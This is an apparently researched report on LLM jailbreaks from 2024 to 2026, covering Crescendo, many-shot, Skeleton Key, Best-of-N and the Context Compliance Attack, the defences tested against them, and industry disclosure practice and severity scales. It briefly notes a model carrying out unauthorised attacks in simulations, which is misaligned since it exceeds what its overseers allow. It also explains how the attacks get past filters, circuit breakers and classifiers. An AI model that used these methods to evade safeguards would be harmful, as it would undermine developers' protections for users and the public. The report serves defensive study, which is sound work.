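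The study also measured the defence's side effects, which Anthropic had not done for its warning. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than before and did equally well on a task that it could solve only by learning from examples. Its score on a standard test of conversation went from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a difference that could be due to chance. But in long ordinary conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22% of the time. Ackerman and Panickssery attributed this to style, since the fine-tuned model used fewer lists and explained less. They also tried a variant of the training that flattened the curves even more, but abandoned it because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour in the invented dialogues.

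There is little evidence about later commercial models. Peng and colleagues tested many-shot prompts on GPT-4o with 100 harmful requests, and none worked, whereas Microsoft's researchers had often succeeded against GPT-4. OpenAI may have improved its training, or the two teams' prompts may have differed too much to compare. The jailbreak evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July 2026, uses multi-turn attacks from the company's internal red-teaming. It reports one combined score, with no separate result for many-shot jailbreaking or any other published technique.

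### Crescendo against circuit breakers

In July 2025, Microsoft researchers, including two of Crescendo's inventors, tested the attack against a defence that had done very well on other jailbreaks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) compares Meta's ordinary safety-trained Llama 3, in its 8-billion-parameter size, with a version that had "circuit breakers", a further round of fine-tuning by Zou and colleagues that tries to interrupt a model when it begins to produce harmful content.

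Circuit breakers work on a model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token. Zou and colleagues froze a copy of the original model and trained a second copy on examples of harmful content. The training penalty for each example was

max(0, cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two copies' representations of the same harmful text. The penalty is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls to 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore pushes the second copy away from the internal states in which the original would have written the harmful answer. A separate penalty keeps its representations of harmless text close to the original's.

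Zou and colleagues had reported that circuit breakers cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8% on average. Microsoft's researchers used PyRIT to run Crescendo automatically, 20 times on each of ten harmful tasks, with the tool's usual limits on turns and deletions. The automated scorer counted 64.2% of runs against the ordinary model as successes, compared with 54.2% of runs against the model with circuit breakers.

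The gap between 54.2% and 3.8% is large, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tasks, attacks and judges. The fall from 64.2% to 54.2% is a fairer measure of the defence's effect on Crescendo, and it is small. The effect also varied by task. The attack's success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for Molotov cocktail instructions, hardly changed for a drug recipe, and rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for a firearm conversion.

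With 20 runs per task, each task's success rate should be a multiple of 5%, but most are not. Some runs must be missing from the count, perhaps because of technical errors. The published rates fit 83 successes in 153 counted runs for the model with circuit breakers and 111 in 173 for the ordinary model. Counting all the missing runs as failures would lower the rates to about 42% and 56%. Even the lower figure is more than ten times the 3.8% for single-message attacks, so the main conclusion still holds.

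The automated scorer was a second source of error. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it written criteria for each task, but its verdicts did not always match their definition of a successful jailbreak. They had also written the criteria without guidance from official policy or subject specialists. They therefore carried out the attacks by hand and checked the results themselves for the five conversations they studied in depth. They did not report how often the scorer was wrong or in which direction, so 54.2% is best read as the share of runs that an AI model judged successful.

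### Why the defence missed the attack

The five conversations helped explain why a defence that stops single messages can miss Crescendo. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal representations whether it was processing harmful or harmless text. They used only single-message exchanges as training data, and the probes were right more than 99% of the time on new examples of that kind.

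The researchers then took the final, harmful answer from each Crescendo conversation and measured what share of its tokens the probes classified as harmful, first with only the last request as context and then with more and more of the earlier conversation. For the same answer, the share tended to fall as the context grew. In most of the conversations, the biggest drop came from adding just one earlier exchange. When they replaced the whole conversation with a direct request for the forbidden material, the share rose sharply. The circuit breakers presumably failed because the conversation kept the internal states they had been trained to disrupt from appearing.

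Another experiment bears on the common explanation that models trust text they wrote themselves. The researchers presented the whole earlier conversation as though the user had written it. The probes' results hardly changed, so the model did not seem to give its own replies special weight. Hiding the earlier replies from the model made the final answer look more harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others, where the user's harmless-sounding questions were probably the main reason the answer looked less harmful. This evidence comes from five conversations and two closely related small models. The researchers warned that the probes might be detecting some other difference between the training examples and the Crescendo conversations rather than harm.

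The results support the principle behind Microsoft's 2024 fix, a filter that examines a whole conversation. But Microsoft's researchers attacked the two Llama models without the company's filters, so the experiments don't measure how well that filter or the AI Watchdog has held up. The failure of circuit breakers fits the pessimism of Russinovich and Salem, who in the same month counted only output filters as a defence against such attacks.

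### Skeleton Key on later models

Of the three techniques, Skeleton Key has the least evidence about whether its fixes lasted. The outside tests by Peng and colleagues, TechRadar and Dreadnode did not try the attack against Microsoft's Prompt Shields or on Copilot, so they cannot show whether the protection Microsoft announced in June 2024 worked then or still works.

Dreadnode's result on Llama Scout shows that the technique also worked on a model newer than those on Microsoft's list. Meta released Llama Scout the year after Microsoft said it had warned the affected vendors.

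The most promising repair was GPT-4's tendency to rank system messages above the user's, which Microsoft had only observed. OpenAI now measures related abilities in each new model. One test puts hostile instructions in the results a model gets from search and other tools, and checks whether the model ignores them. OpenAI reports scores of 0.423 for GPT-5.1 and 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, where 1 appears to be a perfect score. In August 2026 it added a test closer to Skeleton Key, in which GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, tries to override the system message with a user message. GPT-Red can control only one message per attempt, so the test does not cover an attacker who first gets the model to accept a new rule and then exploits it in later messages.

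The improvement from 0.423 to 0.910 suggests that models have become much better at recognising which instructions to follow. But it applies to known attacks by third parties, whereas a Skeleton Key attack comes from the user the model is supposed to help. Third-party instructions, such as those in a search result, are probably easier to resist, because the model can ignore them completely and still do what the user wants.

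### Moving the defence into classifiers

Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs have a large advantage over training the main model, because a developer can quickly retrain a small classifier on a new attack and leave the main model unchanged. Anthropic took this approach with its Constitutional Classifiers, which Bullwinkel and colleagues listed in 2025 among the leading defences that future work on multi-turn attacks should cover.

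OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 describes in detail how such a system worked by mid-2026. The system covers two subjects, biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation touches on either subject. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about safety policy, identifies the content's risk category and blocks the answer if the risk is too high. Sol and Terra, the second-largest model, also have activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If the activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue.

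OpenAI reported the system's recall, meaning the share of high-risk examples that it caught, on a test set that it had deliberately made difficult.

| | Caught from the prompt | Caught from the answer | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are higher than either column alone, so an example presumably counts as caught if either check flagged it. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, together they would catch about 99% of the biology examples and 95% of the cybersecurity ones. They actually caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples, barely more than the answer check caught alone, because an example that got past one check usually got past the other too. Adding another layer therefore helps much less than it would if the mistakes were independent, at least when the layers are similar.

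Crescendo may also get past activation classifiers, which read a model's internal representations. The probes in Microsoft's study worked in a similar way, and they failed to detect harmful content once a gradual conversation surrounded it. OpenAI's classifiers would share this weakness if the company had trained them mainly on single exchanges. The second check would help if it judges the text itself without relying on the model's internal state.

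Stricter classifiers also block legitimate work. OpenAI estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but says they can cause "friction for benign users", who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Sol itself refuses less. In OpenAI's biology tests, it handled 98.9% of harmless requests without refusing, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, while its rate of safe answers to the most serious requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 when OpenAI tested the model alone. These results fit a strategy of letting the model refuse less and relying on classifiers to catch the worst cases.

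The strategy leaves out most of what the 2024 attacks produced. Crescendo succeeded most easily on political misinformation and self-harm, which are outside the two areas these classifiers cover. OpenAI has other safeguards for such subjects, but a good result on biology or cyberattacks doesn't show whether those safeguards work.

### How a long task changes the odds

OpenAI argues that an occasional jailbreak matters less for cyberattacks than for a single dangerous answer. A serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and if each step needed a new jailbreak, the attacker's work would multiply. A classifier that caught only 2% of harmful steps, each independently of the others, would still interrupt a 100-step attack about 87% of the time.

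A universal jailbreak defeats this defence because the same technique works on every step, so the steps are no longer independent. OpenAI therefore focused its testing on universal jailbreaks. Its automated searches for them used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors, equivalent to about 80 years on a single processor.

OpenAI measured the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the blocking systems switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking switched on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, that figure fell to 0%.

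The 0% figure is better evidence than the general assurances of 2024, because OpenAI gave results from before and after the fix and checked that the jailbroken model was still capable. But it applies to one attack, which the defenders had found themselves and could study while they built the fix. OpenAI also gave four private red-teaming organisations more than a month with the system from 3 June 2026, and said it had mitigated everything they found before the launch on 9 July. Judging how well the safeguards resist variants requires knowing what testers found after each round of repairs.

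### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested advanced models since November 2023, is the most important outside source because it tests many companies' systems before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 models. AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

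They also found that some of these jailbreaks had become much harder to discover. AISI compared how long an expert needed to find a universal attack on the biological misuse safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. The second took about 40 times as long. According to the summary of his talk in *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said some models went from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The two accounts agree, since 40 times 10 minutes is a little under 7 hours.

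The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations and wrote of "huge strides". AISI was more careful, warning that progress was not universal because the strength of safeguards varied greatly with the developer, the type of request and whether the model's weights were public. Its comparison covers only one pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI also noted that the attacks on the two systems performed similarly once the testers had found them, so the extra hours delayed the attack but did not make it less useful.

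Expert time is nevertheless a better measure of a defence than the success rate of a known attack, because it accounts for the attacker's ability to adapt. Seven hours is a serious obstacle to a casual user but a minor one to an organised group. The measure's main drawback is that only the first person to find a universal jailbreak has to spend that time. If that person shares it, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the developer notices and blocks it.

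Davies attributed the gains to the effort developers put into safeguards, not to smarter models. According to the summary of his talk, models' scores on capability benchmarks correlated only weakly with their resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), so differences in capability account for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. On this evidence, greater capability alone is unlikely to fix the 2024 weaknesses.

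Measuring safeguards by the hours an expert needs to break them may also soon become outdated. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can find the jailbreaks, those hours matter less than the cost of computing and the number of attempts a developer allows before suspending an account.

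AISI also tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds and reported its jailbreaks to OpenAI, which then improved the system. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave its abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

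OpenAI had an incentive to describe these tests favourably, so its unflattering admission is credible. The speed needs more caution, because AISI's testers could read the safety model's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message. Ordinary attackers have none of this access and would presumably need longer. In September 2026, AISI published results on OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, but these concerned attacks that the model carried out in simulations without authorisation, not users getting past its safeguards.

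## Later disclosures and the first shared rules, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 each company that found a jailbreak decided for itself whom to warn, how long to wait before publishing and how to describe the danger. Over the next two years the largest developers set up a shared channel for warnings and began drafting a common severity scale. The finder apparently still decided how much notice to give, and developers outside the group still depended on someone choosing to warn them.

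### Best-of-N and notice through the Frontier Model Forum

Six months after the Skeleton Key post, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, described an attack in which software repeatedly sends a model the same forbidden request, with small random changes to the text, picture or recording each time, until one version gets an answer. Three of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which also helped fund the project, and one of them, Mrinank Sharma, had co-written the many-shot paper.

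The researchers took 159 requests from HarmBench and allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each. They got harmful answers to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o, 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% from Gemini 1.5 Pro. When they sent each request once, unchanged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. Making 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and got harmful answers to half the requests. Circuit breakers, which would also do badly against Crescendo, failed to stop 52% of the requests after 10,000 attempts.

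Hughes and colleagues manually checked every answer their automatic grader flagged. They also reported switching off the Gemini API's optional safety filter, because an attacker would do the same. Microsoft had not given such details with its Skeleton Key list.

The success rate followed a power law, as it had with many-shot jailbreaking:

−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b)

Here ASR is the share of requests that the attack breaks within N attempts, a sets the height of the curve and b sets how quickly it falls. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results, 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, imply a b of about 0.28. If the trend continued, 100,000 attempts would break about 88% of the requests. The researchers tested such forecasts by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the result at 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. A developer can therefore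 run a small test and estimate the share of requests an attacker would break with many more attempts, which is more useful than a single success rate.

Before publishing, the researchers disclosed the vulnerability to other frontier AI labs through the Frontier Model Forum, according to their LessWrong post, also titled *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. This improved on the 2024 practice, in which each finder drew up its own list of companies to notify. Amazon and Meta had joined the Forum's four founders in May 2024, according to its *Publications* page, so one message could reach OpenAI, Google and Meta, the three large rivals whose models the researchers had attacked. It would not have reached Gray Swan, a security company whose hardened model, Cygnet, was jailbroken on 67% of requests, but the researchers may have told it separately.

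The researchers did not say how much notice they gave the other labs or what those labs did with it. A warned company would have had few quick options, because the attack exploits the randomness in a model's answers and its sensitivity to trivial changes in the input. Limiting the number of attempts would help, and filters might too. In a discussion below the post, one researcher said they expected input and output classifiers to change the slope of the curve "significantly", but the group had not yet tested this. The researchers released their code so that others could test defences. The peer-reviewed version, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2025), added OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to the systems the attack had beaten.

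### Microsoft's Context Compliance Attack

In March 2025 Microsoft published the Context Compliance Attack, a jailbreak that exploits the way services handle conversation history. A language model has no memory between messages, so it needs the whole conversation again for every reply. Many services rely on the customer's software to store and resend the conversation, and they do not check whether the customer has altered it. The attacker inserts an invented reply in which the model seems to have already agreed to help, and the model then tends to continue as if it had. Many-shot jailbreaking uses hundreds of invented dialogues to get a similar effect.

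Mark Russinovich announced the attack in Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, and a short paper of the same name by Russinovich and Salem (2025) gave the results. They tried 11 tasks on each of 18 models, up to five times per task, checked the answers by hand, and counted a task as a success if any attempt worked. The paper reports the outcome for every model and task, which Microsoft had not done for Skeleton Key.

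Microsoft also tested one of its own models this time, Phi-4. The attack worked on it for seven of the 11 tasks, compared with six for OpenAI's o1, ten for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 11 for both sizes of Llama 3.1. Only the two Llama 2 models resisted every time. Including Phi-4 slightly weakens the sceptical reading of the 2024 announcements, whose results had left out Microsoft's own models. But Phi-4 is a small model whose weights anyone can download, so a bad result for it is less embarrassing than one for Copilot would have been.

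Microsoft said that Copilot and ChatGPT were not susceptible because they keep the conversation on their own servers, where a user cannot edit it. It reported no test of either product, but the reasoning is sound for this attack. The difference between products also illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on the system around a model. GPT-4o failed on nine of the 11 tasks when the researchers could supply the history, but someone using OpenAI's own chat product could not have attacked it this way. Microsoft named only its own assistant and that of its close partner, but Claude.ai, which had not accepted invented histories in 2024 either, was presumably not susceptible.

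Microsoft proposed that providers either store the conversation history themselves, as Copilot does, or sign it. Russinovich and Salem noted that storing every user's conversations is expensive. To sign the history, the provider computes a short code from the conversation and a secret key, and sends the code with each reply. When the customer sends the history back, the provider computes the code again. If the customer has changed even one word, the codes won't match and the provider can reject the request.

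A signature check is closer to a software patch than anything in the 2024 announcements, because it either passes or fails regardless of how persuasive the invented text is. However, it detects only invented replies. In Crescendo, the model wrote its earlier replies itself, so the signature would be valid. A many-shot prompt can arrive as a single long message from the user, with no false history to detect. Signing would also hinder developers who write sample replies into a conversation to show a model the style they want, a drawback that Microsoft did not discuss.

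People who run a downloaded model control its input completely. Russinovich and Salem suggested building the signature check into such a model, so that it would reject unsigned conversation history. Anyone with the weights could presumably remove the check with further training. Microsoft also recommended its Azure content filters as an extra layer but, as in 2024, did not say how much they reduced the attack's success.

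Microsoft said in both 2024 posts that it had warned other vendors. Neither its Context Compliance post nor Russinovich and Salem's paper mentions a warning. Microsoft may have given one anyway, but the omission is some evidence that it did not, since it had mentioned its warnings both times before. A short warning would have been more useful here than with Crescendo, because providers could have started work on a specific fix. Microsoft released an automated version of the attack in PyRIT at the same time.

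The paper also credited earlier work less carefully. Its nine references include Anthropic's many-shot paper but not the 2023 work by Li and colleagues, who had also put invented exchanges into a conversation's history. Russinovich and Salem had cited that work in the Crescendo paper, so they knew of it.

### Agreements between developers

The Frontier Model Forum announced its information-sharing agreement on 28 March 2025. Hughes and colleagues had already used the Forum to pass on a jailbreak, so the agreement formalized something its members had begun to do. The Forum published a progress update in February 2026 and a brief on information sharing and incident response that May. According to the Forum's copy of the testimony, its executive director told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that it had established a "first-of-its-kind" mechanism for sharing information on threats. The director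 also named the six member firms as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Five of those six were on Microsoft's Crescendo list. Mistral and Cohere were not on that list and are not members of the Forum. Alibaba, DeepSeek and 01.AI, the Chinese developers of three model families on which the Context Compliance Attack worked, are not members either. The agreement therefore helps most among companies that were already warning each other. Anyone who finds a jailbreak and wants to warn every affected developer still has to write to the non-members individually.

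The sharing is also private, which suits its purpose but leaves outsiders unable to tell how many jailbreaks members have shared or how quickly they acted on them. The Forum is particularly cautious about publishing material on hacking, and says on its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page that experts review all of it first because of the "information hazards". Anthropic had hoped in April 2024 that developers would learn to share exploits openly, but the Forum's members have instead developed a habit of sharing them with one another.

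In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models. Because both companies must consent to such an exchange, it removes obstacles such as the lack of API access that had prevented Microsoft from running its automated tool on Claude 2. Each company also has a reason to test fairly, since the other is about to publish results on its models. But the arrangement was voluntary and covered only these two developers.

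### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a government intervened for the first time in the events described here. Satter (2026) reported for Reuters, in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns*, that the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models over "alleged national security concerns". Anthropic had therefore disabled what he called a version of Mythos, its model line known for hacking ability. The model was Claude Fable 5, launched that month. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give a more specific cause, an alleged jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards.

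Their word "alleged" matters, since Reuters did not mention a jailbreak. But Anthropic's conduct afterwards fits their account. It announced Fable 5's return on 30 June and, in the same post, proposed an industry framework for scoring jailbreaks, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). In a follow-up, Anthropic said there was no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and that having one would let developers and governments discuss the risks "in consistent terms". Anthropic had an obvious interest in such a scale, since a government had just taken its product off the market.

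If a jailbreak did cause the suspension, the case reversed the usual sequence of disclosure. The government acted first, and the vendor had to satisfy it before customers could regain access. The government also issued its order without any public measure of how severe a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model.

Anthropic's follow-up did define what counts as a breach of its own product. It listed the cyber uses that Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block, such as writing ransomware, and those they should allow, such as fixing known flaws in code. It left out other tricks. Getting Claude to reveal its system message, for example, does not count as a security risk, and Anthropic publishes those messages itself. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft had defined a breach this way in 2024.

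### Two drafts of a severity scale

Anthropic called its draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The Frontier Model Forum followed with Version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which the press reported in November 2026. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), Tom's Hardware described the two as "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version.

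Both borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which gives software flaws a severity score. Both cover only hacking.

| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain, and how many kinds of task it covers | Capability gain, and its scope |
| How easily harm could follow | Ease of weaponisation, and how easily an attacker can find the technique | Ease of deployment, and ease of discovery |
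| Final rating | Five levels, from informational to critical | Low to critical |
| Effect of no capability gain | Scoring stops at the lowest level | Capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest |
| Status | Early draft, open to comment | Open to comment until 21 December 2026 |

The Forum scores each of its four factors from 0 to 3. For capability gain, 0 means that the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools or models provide, and 3 means that the model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards. For ease of deployment, 0 means that an expert has to steer the technique throughout, and 3 means that a novice can start it with little effort. The Forum then combines the scores into one rating.

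Jailbreaks with the same total score can differ greatly. One that scores 3 for capability gain and scope and 0 for ease of deployment and discovery totals 6, and so does one that scores 1 for the first two and 2 for the others. The first would give a well-funded expert everything the model can do, while the second would give many people something minor. Capability gain limits the final rating, presumably to separate such cases.

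Both scales measure gain against a standard that changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time would have been rated severe, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it then. Today the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating, since every scanner detects the flaw.

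This makes sense as a measure of added risk, and it addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that people judge AI misuse without asking what attackers can already do. But because the comparison includes other AI models with weaker safeguards, a careless developer that releases a capable model lowers the measured severity of jailbreaks on everyone else's models.

The three techniques of 2024 would probably score very low on either scale. Crescendo succeeded most easily on misinformation and self-harm, which both scales leave out, and Anthropic itself said in 2024 that the models of the time did not yet pose catastrophic risks. An older scheme would treat them quite differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, uses the formula

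score = 10 × (0.25·V + 0.15·M + 0.30·S + 0.30·F)

V is the share of vendors that the technique affects, M the share of models, S the share of subjects on which it works and F the average quality of the answers. 0DIN's example affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with a quality of 80%, and scores 6.95. A technique that worked on every vendor, model and subject at the same quality would score 9.4. Skeleton Key would score near the top if Microsoft's claims about it are right.

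0DIN's score measures how widespread a weakness is, which helps someone decide which companies to warn. The new scales estimate how much damage one jailbreak could do, which matters more to a government or to a developer choosing what to fix first. The Forum advises against relying on its framework during the comment period, so the framework does not yet serve either purpose in practice. Kumari reports in *Explained* (2026) that the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks in the meantime.

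She also reports Microsoft's view that the severity of an incident depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not on the technique alone. A rating issued when somebody reports a jailbreak cannot include those consequences, because nobody knows them yet. Anthropic's draft partly allows for this by treating the calculated score as a minimum, which its staff may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for instance, when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability that will take a long time to repair. Many-shot jailbreaking fits that description well because it exploits a model's ability to learn from examples.

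### Finders outside the companies

Anthropic's draft gives outside researchers a reason to report privately. A technique scores 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and publishing it raises that score to the maximum, which increases its total severity. This matches the logic of an embargo, but it also lets a developer describe a serious weakness as less severe because few people know about it.

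Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic provided any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release. Yet he and Barton-Cooper write that the labs listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for fixes and do not promise to act. A shared scale could reduce the disputes about severity, but the drafts do not address timetables or commitments to act.

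The pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny, who had publicly announced the "Godmode" jailbreak in 2024, claimed in July 2026 to have found a universal jailbreak but decided to withhold it for a disclosure period. This gave developers time, but outsiders could not check the claim.

An independent test published days later offers only indirect evidence. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI attacked four models and estimated the cost of breaking each one. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would probably need to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists. This does not refute Pliny's claim, because a skilled person may find a jailbreak that a fixed-budget search misses. The AI Security Institute, with far more access, had found several universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6.

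Breaking SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 across every subject FAR.AI tested, and $24 for hacking alone. Some of the successful attacks used components from public forums and code repositories that FAR.AI thought a person could find in about fifteen minutes. SpaceXAI, which did worst in the test, was not among the Forum's six members in June, so it was not part of the industry's main channel for warnings.
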